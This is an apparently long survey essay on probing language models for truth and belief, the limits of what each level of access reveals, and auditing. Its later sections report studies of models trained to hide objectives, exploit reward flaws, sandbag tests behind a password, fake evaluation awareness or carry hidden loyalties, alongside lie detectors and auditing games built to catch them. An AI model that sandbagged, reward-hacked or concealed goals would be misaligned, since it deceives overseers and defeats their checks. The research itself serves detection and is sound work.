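Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns each of three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into an experiment. The first criterion, information, requires that the property be decodable from the activations, including on new inputs.

The second is use, which the experimenter tests by editing an activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give the same readings as before. The network should then do its task worse in the way we would expect. For example, if the edit removes grammatical number, a model that gave "is" nearly all the probability should now split it between "is" and "are". If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably disturbed something else.

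The third criterion is that the state can misrepresent the property. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Harding distinguishes such a state from one that carries no information about parts of speech and so can't misrepresent them.

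Misrepresentation is especially important for truth probes. If a model has learned a popular myth as fact, a probe for what the model represents as true should label the myth true. A probe that labels every statement correctly may be measuring something the model doesn't rely on.

### A search for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without telling the probe which answers are correct. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

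1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". This removes the obvious difference between the two groups, which is the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability, p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text, by minimising the average of

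(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving 0.5 to everything.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one.

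Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. In another test, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the probe detected information in the model about which answer was correct, rather than which answer the model was about to write.

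### Other properties with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out knowledge. Let h be 1 if a question has some yes-or-no property, such as having an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe gives p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. So every property of this kind has a probe with a loss of 0.

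The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. The probe's output must flip between the "Yes" and "No" texts for the same question. A linear probe can do this only if the activations already make it easy to read whether the answer matches h, the same two-bit comparison as before. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with the language model Chinchilla.

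In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS could no longer tell whether a review was positive better than chance. In many training runs, it instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to detect her opinion instead of the review's. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

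The third experiment is more realistic because the prompts never gave Alice's opinion of the text in question. They included examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

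Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than tracking Alice's opinion.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix the method for cases where another feature is more prominent than knowledge. That could help with bananas and sheds, but a character's beliefs are harder to exclude. They are as consistent as knowledge, so adding more rules of logic to the loss wouldn't rule them out. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

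### Probes trained on labelled statements

The obvious alternative is to train the probe on statements labeled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains an MLP probe on statements about subjects such as animals and cities and tests it on a subject it hasn't seen. They applied it to LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would score about 50%.

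| Layer | Scientific facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, after training on other negations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

A score well below 50% means that the probe often gave a statement and its negation the same label. This would happen if the probe detected whether the words belong together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do in both sentences. The training data for the last column included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences.

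In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reached a more positive conclusion using simple, carefully chosen statements. They argue that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. True and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the activations, and probes trained on one dataset worked on others. When the researchers changed the activations, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The simplest probe, the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, generalised as well as the others and had a stronger causal effect.

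Of Harding's criteria, this probe meets the one for information, and the interventions are good evidence of use. But the criterion for use also requires that the edit leave other properties unchanged, including close alternatives to truth, such as whether most people would agree with the statement. To test for misrepresentation, we would find a myth that the model labels true, check that the probe also classifies it as true, edit only the feature the probe measures, and see whether the model then labels the myth false. Making a model treat "Paris is in Japan" as true doesn't test this, because that edit introduces an error instead of correcting one.

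### How far truth directions generalise

If a direction stands for truth in general, it should separate true from false statements of every kind. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Its main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked almost every false one above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and a general one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the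 variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers.

Probing too early a layer can therefore produce a false "truth" direction. But this doesn't explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, which came from late layers of an older model. The model itself may also matter, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

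Other changes also affected the probes at layer 25:

- **Counting.** A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists got 0.82, so their truth was decodable, but along a different direction.
- **Arithmetic.** Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could do these sums, so it may not have known the answers.
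- **Instructions.** Without instructions, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts. When the prompt asked the model to judge each statement, this rose to 1.0.

The instructions also changed the directions. For simple facts, the direction found with the question "Is the following correct?" was almost at right angles to the one found without it. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) also finds that generalising across types of conversation may be harder than earlier work suggested, especially when a lie comes early in the conversation.

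These results are evidence against a single truth direction that works at every layer and in every prompt. A model could still have several states for different kinds of truth, or represent truth only after someone asks about it. Even where a probe works, "truth" may not be the right name for what it detects.

### Three names that fit the same training data

Suppose we train a probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The first is true, most people believe it, and almost any speaker would say it, while the second is false and nobody would say it. Suppose the model also represents a character, Victor, who sells cigarettes and claims they are harmless.

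Suppose an activation is (t, b, v), where t is 1 if the statement is true, b is 1 if most people believe it and v is 1 if Victor would say it. Each is −1 otherwise. In training, the activations are always (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1), so any weights with a positive sum classify them perfectly. The probe with the widest margin uses equal weights, and labels a statement "true" if t + b + v is above 0. New statements separate the three properties:

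| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Would Victor say it? | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use only 10% of their brains | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cigarettes are harmless | no | no | yes | no |
| Botanically, a pumpkin is a berry | yes | no | no | no |
| Tobacco once served as money in Virginia | yes | no | yes | yes |

The first statement shows that the probe doesn't track truth alone, and the second shows that it doesn't track Victor's opinion alone. "Widely believed" fits the probe's answers to the first three statements, so a researcher who stopped there would have wrongly chosen that description. The fourth statement shows that the probe tracks a mixture of truth, Victor's opinion and what is widely believed.

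Intervening on the training statements wouldn't help, since reversing the probe's direction changes t, b and v together. We would have to change t alone, on statements where the three properties differ. The result could also depend on the task. A model might use t to answer a factual question, b to imitate a web forum and v to write Victor's lines, so an effect on one task wouldn't show how the model uses the state in the others.

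Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which no method can recover separately if every change in the data affects both. Harding accepts that when two properties can't be separated, there may be no fact of the matter about which one the activations represent. Separating truth from related properties gets harder as models become more capable. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe trained on labelled data needs accurate human labels, which are hard to get for facts that a model encodes but people don't know. Statements about those facts would also best separate "true" from "what human experts believe".

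### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what an internal state would need to be usefully called a belief. Researchers can measure people's beliefs by offering bets or by paying for forecasts in a way that rewards honesty, but a language model can't collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers can inspect a model's internal states, however, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks statements as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. They argue that even a system trained only to predict words could have such a tag, because tracking the truth may help it predict.

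They propose four standards, which a state can meet to different degrees:

- **Accuracy.** The readings are mostly right on subjects that we expect the model to know about.
- **Coherence.** The readings for related statements fit together, as with a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity.** The model represents truth in the same way across subjects.
- **Use.** The state helps determine the output.

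No single standard is enough. CCS enforces a simple form of coherence, and Alice's opinions satisfied it. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier probes were accurate on ordinary facts but incoherent, and the results on counting and arithmetic are evidence against uniformity. Even together, the standards don't automatically exclude a well-informed character whose views the model uses when it writes, but they rule out many weaker candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that no state in a language model may meet the standards, in which case they think talking about the model's beliefs would probably not be useful.

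Lie detection is a practical test because it requires cases where a model's beliefs and statements differ. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors in the study worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. This may be because a detector can recognise a prompted lie from the instruction to lie, without detecting any belief. A judge that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

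A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception, because a model can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models do this reliably.

### Models that describe activations in words

A probe can only assign labels that someone picked in advance. A newer approach is to train a language model to answer open questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a general version. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the researcher inserts the activations at the placeholders.

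*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three kinds of training data. The first is a set of conversations about activations, from an earlier project called LatentQA. The second consists of yes-or-no classification tasks. In the third, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of web text and predicts the words before or after it. This third kind needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much as they like.

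*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to check whether a model believes it is being tested or in real use. The researchers take activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model and compare the oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment". They ask the question with the two words in both orders, in case the oracle tends to give the last one a higher score.

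An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in the activations and the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts after further training. When an oracle does report a concept, it may have reconstructed the prompt and answered from that, because activations usually contain enough information to recover much of the text.

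### Whether a description comes from the activation or the prompt

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods for this problem. LIT trains the describing model on LatentQA, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model without that training. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, the same model received the original text and no activations.

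| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Ministral 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 38 | 27 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage, so high scores on these questions can't show that a method extracts anything beyond the prompt. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and asked an ordinary copy of Llama to answer from the reconstruction. The copy got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 84% for LIT. This shows that reconstructing the prompt would be enough for most of LIT's success, though it doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

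A better test uses facts that only the target model was trained on. Li and colleagues invented people, trained the target model on their biographies and asked the describing model about them. When a person's country matched what the name suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the countries among the people, and to 0% when they used invented names and countries. For the shuffled people, the describing model's answers fitted the original facts better than the ones the target had learned, so the answers were apparently based on the names.

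They also reversed the setup, so that the describing model contained the facts about the invented people and the target didn't. A faithful description should then have included none of these facts, but LIT's answers matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these matches may have been due to chance, because each question had few possible answers.

The zeros are hard to interpret because the facts may have been hard to read from the target's activations by any method. In a later version with more people and fewer possible answers, an ordinary probe trained on those activations got only 18% to 38% right. Li and colleagues also didn't test activation oracles, which have more varied training. *Activation Oracles* includes a more demanding test, in which the oracle has to describe information that the text doesn't state, using activations from specially trained models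 that weren't used in its training.

Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which the target and the describing model would give different answers. If inserting the target's activations changes the describing model's answer to match the target's, the description probably reports something about the target. For the question about tests and real use, the useful prompts would look like a test but be treated by the model as real use, or the reverse. On all other prompts, "the model believes this is a test" and "this text looks like a test" lead to the same answer.

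## What each level of access lets an investigator observe

"The model believes this is a test" and "this text looks like a test" are rival claims, and what an investigator may see and change determines whether they can be told apart. A chatbot's user sees only text, while a researcher with the model's weights can edit any activation. Each level of access separates some rival claims and leaves others equivalent:

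| Level of access | What it adds | Rival claims that can remain equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | The model's answers to chosen prompts | The model can't do a task, or it hides its ability |
| Output scores | The probability of every possible next token | Two networks whose last layers use different coordinates |
| Activations | The internal values for chosen inputs | The output depends on one copy of a signal, or on another |
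| Weights, with free intervention | Every step of the computation and the effect of any change | A feature came from the training data, or from the random starting weights |
| Training data and checkpoints | What the model learned from, and when each feature appeared | The same data would always produce the feature, or it appeared by luck |
| Retraining | The effect of changing the data, design or random seed | A neuron has one broad job, or three related ones |

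An investigator might have samples of the training data but not the weights, so these levels don't form a strict order. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes among querying a model, seeing its parameters, reading how it was trained and being able to retrain it. External researchers can often only query the model, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a company's own teams may have full access.

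### Text and output scores

Even text outputs may not come from the model alone. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists hidden steps between a model and the reader, including retrieval, personalisation and post-processing. If a chatbot's behaviour changes, an outsider can't tell whether the company replaced the model or only changed its instructions.

Output scores give much more detail than text alone. Someone who sees only text could estimate the probabilities by repeating a prompt, but estimating a probability of one in a million would take millions of attempts.

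Scores also reveal the width of the last layer. In Lee and Kondor's setting, each score is the dot product of an activation of d numbers with a readout vector for one token. Suppose d is 2 and the readout vectors for three tokens are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1):

| Activation | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| (1, −4) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (h₁, h₂) | h₁ | h₁ + h₂ | 2h₁ + h₂ |

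The third score is always the sum of the first two, so an outsider could work out that two numbers lie behind the three scores. In general, we can put the scores for N prompts in a table S, with one row per prompt and one column per token. Then

S = HΛᵀ

where H holds the N activations and Λ the readout vectors. The rank of S, which is the number of rows that aren't combinations of other rows, can't exceed d. It equals d if the activations and the readout vectors each span all d dimensions. Pythia-1b has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but the scores for 3,000 prompts would have a rank of at most 2,048, the width of its residual stream.

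If the model returns log probabilities instead of scores, subtracting one token's value from all the others in the row removes the unknown constant. The rank is harder to judge if the values are rounded or if the service returns only the few most likely tokens.

The scores reveal the number of dimensions but not the axes, because of the linear-head theorem. They may also not depend on part of the activation. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that training on outputs does not constrain any component that the readout does not use. If the readout does not use the third number in the last layer, that number could record whether the text is in French, or nothing at all, without changing the scores.

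### When outputs determine the weights

Outputs can sometimes determine a network's weights almost completely. Suppose a network with one neuron computes a·tanh(bx), its output approaches 2 as x grows, and its slope at x = 0 is 6. The limit implies that a is 2 or −2, and the slope at x = 0 is ab, so ab = 6. The weights (a, b) are therefore (2, 3) or (−2, −3), which give the same output for every x.

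The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and no redundancy, the outputs for all inputs determine the weights up to the order and signs of the neurons. If some neurons are redundant, the outputs don't determine all the weights. For example, two neurons that both compute tanh(3x) could have output weights of 1 and 1, or 0.5 and 1.5, and the network's outputs would be the same. If a neuron's output weight is 0, its input weight could be anything.

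Testing a finite number of inputs may be enough to determine a network's output on every input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) considers networks of a known design with q weights. It proves that, for almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, two such networks that agree on those inputs agree on every input. The networks must be analytic, which means that a power series describes them near every point. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or SiLU neurons meet this condition. The result resembles the rule that n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n.

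By the theorem, a network's outputs on enough inputs determine the function it computes, but not its weights. For a model with a billion weights, this would take about two billion inputs and perfectly precise outputs. The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, and text does not.

For ReLU networks, no finite set of inputs is enough. Suppose we test a network at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and it computes

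ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

The network outputs 0 at every test point and 0.1 at x = 0.5, which lies between test points. Doubling the output weights raises the output at x = 0.5 to 0.2 and changes none of the test results. More tests would leave smaller gaps, but a narrower spike could always fit into one. Sarangi and colleagues prove that a ReLU network that agrees with another on enough random inputs is probably close to it on average. That result is of little help in looking for a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a billion.

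An investigator who can see the hidden activations needs fewer inputs to recover the weights. For feed-forward networks with suitable neurons, such as tanh, the number of inputs only has to exceed the width of the widest layer, except for a negligible set of unusual weights and inputs. The investigator undoes the nonlinear function and solves linear equations. For example, if a neuron's value before the function is 3 when x = 1 and 5 when x = 2, its weight is 2 and its offset is 1. This recovers the exact weights, with no doubt about order or sign, because the investigator can see which neuron is which.

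### How much activations add to confidence

Activations don't always reveal much that the output scores leave out. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes on middle layers to predict how badly a model would do on the next token. Much of what the probes detected was the model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gave to any token. Controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector reduced the correlation between the probe's score and the model's loss from 0.514 to 0.289 in GPT-2, and by an average of 60.3% across 14 models.

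The remaining signal varied with model design. In the Pythia family, three training runs with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer had remaining correlations of about 0.10, close to what a useless probe might score. Six other configurations had correlations of 0.21 to 0.38. Pythia-1b and the 1.4-billion-weight model have equally wide residual streams, and both had the signal early in training. The signal persisted in Pythia-1b but disappeared from the larger model, even as the larger model's predictions improved.

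Where the signal remained, it was somewhat useful in practice. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring missed.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The three runs with a weak signal share one configuration, so we can't tell whether the number of layers or the number of heads is responsible. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same general shape but differ in how much of the signal they keep, so training matters too. Carmichael measured only what a linear probe can read and did not measure whether the model uses it.

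An investigator who sees only activations also can't tell which of two identical signals affects the output. In the earlier network that copies a bit to nodes A and B, the investigator must intervene to find out whether the output depends on A, B or both.

### Weights, training data and retraining

With the weights, an investigator can calculate every step and carry out any intervention, but the final weights don't show how the network acquired a feature. Checkpoints helped Yao and colleagues see that a head in layer 13 of pythia-1b took over from two heads in layer 15. The training data can show which texts a feature could have come from. Retraining is the most direct test of a cause. Ravichander and colleagues removed every present-tense sentence from the training data, retrained, and found that a probe could still detect tense.

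Retraining also shows which features depend on chance. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes an ideal case in which perfect training on unlimited data always gives the same last-layer activations, up to a linear map. It extends the analysis to earlier layers, whose activations still pass through nonlinear steps.

The training method can narrow the choice further. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, selects among last layers that give the same outputs. For example, suppose a network multiplies x by v and then by 1/v. Its output is x for every v except 0, but the penalty is

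v² + 1/v²

which is 2 when v = 1 and 4.25 when v = 2. Training that reaches the lowest penalty will choose v = 1 or v = −1. Someone who knows this about the training can infer the scale of the activation, which the outputs alone don't reveal. With more dimensions, rotations stay undetermined, because they don't change the penalty.

### The access argument

The following argument sets a limit on what better probes can do:

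1. The result of a probe is a function of what the investigator's access provides.
2. Some rival claims imply exactly the same observations at a given level of access.
3. Therefore, no probe at that level can separate those claims.

O(A) is everything the investigator would observe if claim A were true. If O(A) = O(B), then g(O(A)) = g(O(B)) for every function g, whether g is a logistic regression, a sparse autoencoder or a method nobody has invented yet. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't distinguish the claims either, because the first test gives the same result under both, so the investigator chooses the same second test, and so on.

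The same holds when observations are random. Bayes' rule says that

P(A | o) / P(B | o) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(o | A) / P(o | B)]

If both claims give every observation o the same probability, the last factor is always 1. Someone who starts out thinking A is three times as likely as B will still think so after a million observations. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues similarly that knowing the exact distribution of the observations doesn't help us choose between models that differ only in their assumptions about hidden attributes. Observations can therefore strongly support a forecast without supporting the explanation behind it.

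The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on the second premise, which investigators have to establish for each pair of claims. We have a proof for changes of coordinates at the last layer, and the two copied bits are a simple example for activations. In most disputes, though, the rival claims predict the same results only on the tests that people have tried. The clock and pizza algorithms gave the same answer to every sum but different scores.

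### Whether simplicity can decide

One objection is that we can choose between equivalent claims without observations, by preferring the simpler one. People do this constantly, and science would be impossible if we had to take every complicated alternative seriously.

But preferring simpler explanations helps find the truth only if the network is likely to be simple in the relevant way. For the network with two copied bits, the smallest circuits were "A only" and "B only", and both were incomplete. In the "sun" and "short" example, the sparsity penalty favoured the wrong dictionary. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes that a prior or a penalty may select a model even when the observations don't identify it.

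The preference has better support when it matches how the network was trained. If we know that training penalised large weights and came close to the minimum, we have evidence for v = 1 or −1 over v = 2. But knowing how the network was trained is a higher level of access. A researcher who has only the outputs and likes small numbers would reach the same conclusion without that evidence.

### Whether wider access can decide

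A second objection is that the investigator can ask for more access. This is often the right response, and the argument allows for it, because its conclusion covers only one level of access at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. While a mouse prepares to move, neurons in both halves of a motor-planning area are active. Each half might sustain its own activity, the halves might be redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. This suggested that the halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other.

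Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in a straight line, so no experiment within that theory could distinguish the two. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that theories are equivalent only relative to what people can observe at the time, which new instruments and background knowledge can change. Their reply applies to many disputes about neural networks, where access to the weights lets investigators observe more, as a new instrument would in physics.

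A different form of underdetermination, associated with the physicist Pierre Duhem, remains even with wider access. An experiment tests a hypothesis only together with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong instead of the hypothesis. A failed interchange intervention could mean that the network doesn't run the proposed algorithm, or that the researcher chose the wrong layer or too simple an alignment map. Hu and colleagues argue that measurement choices affect every conclusion about a mechanism, and that the choice of units is a hypothesis to test.

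### Whether full access leaves anything hidden

The third objection goes further. A neural network is a computer program, so someone with the weights and code can reproduce every activation and the result of every intervention. Two claims that imply the same activations and results don't differ about the computation. According to this objection, any remaining question is about either the amount of computation needed or the choice of description.

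This seems right for the first four of the five claims. Whether a neuron for the Titanic has one function or three depends on a threshold, not on a hidden fact. The same is true of many matches between networks and algorithms under unrestricted alignment maps. People can disagree about which description explains more without supposing that a hidden fact about the network would settle the question.

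The amount of computation required can limit an investigator as much as missing access does. The weights determine whether any prompt triggers an unusual behaviour, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens, which is too many for anyone to check.

The fifth claim, about what a state represents, may also depend on more than the computation. Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on its history. On that view, if a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained network, the two networks would do the same things, but only the trained one would represent anything. No test of the weights could decide whether this view is correct.

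### Auditing games

Several experiments have tested how much an investigator's access matters in practice. In a 2025 game, a red team led by Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that rewarded it, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed.

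That team could use the model only through an API, so it had neither the weights nor the training data. Because only one team had such limited access, the game can't show which kind of access mattered more, or whether the other teams were simply better. It does show that a hidden objective can be easier to find in the training data than in the model's answers.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, widened one team's access during the game. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to identify them:

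| Phase | Methods allowed | Time (person-hours) | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, transcripts and probes on activations | 160 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Training the models | 80 | 2 of 5 |

The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so their answers looked like those of a model that lacked the ability. Probes detected deception in one of them but also raised false alarms. The red team had given some models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that interfered with the probes.

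Training was more informative. A single correct example from the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance and helped the blue team find one it had missed. Some honest models improved too, so a jump in performance didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging may be harder to undo than sandbagging controlled by a password. Their results come from one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

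*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It uses 56 versions of a language model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI agent could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Success (%) |
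|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0 |
| A helper model prompts it to write the user's next message | No | 53.2 |
| A helper model writes the start of its answers | No | 51.6 |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easiest models to audit, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the versions with the strongest training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

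More access can't reduce what an investigator can find out, since they could always ignore the extra access. The agent did worse with more access because it followed false leads. For example, models that had been pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent uses its tools, not which claims the tools could tell apart in principle. Every hidden behaviour in the benchmark also shows up in outputs given the right prompts, which favours tools that search for prompts.

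Access to activations still helped in one case. For a model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose entries pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 15 with a helper model that wrote the start of answers.

### Outsiders and closed models

Anyone can download pythia-1b's weights, training data and checkpoints. Outsiders have had far less access to the most capable models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. METR could see the model's written reasoning and use a version without the usual safeguards, but OpenAI had to approve the report (METR,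 2026).

Access widened in the autumn, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Dmytro Syzov's 2026 report for InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, including details of its models' architecture.

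In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The terms differ:

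- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can sample outputs from relevant checkpoints, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
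- **Transluce** has six weeks with a handful of models and their raw reasoning. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

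Of the four, only Goodfire's has the stated purpose of studying what happens inside the models. The others mainly concern behaviour, training and monitoring, so an investigator could find that a model deceives people without checking which feature is responsible. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

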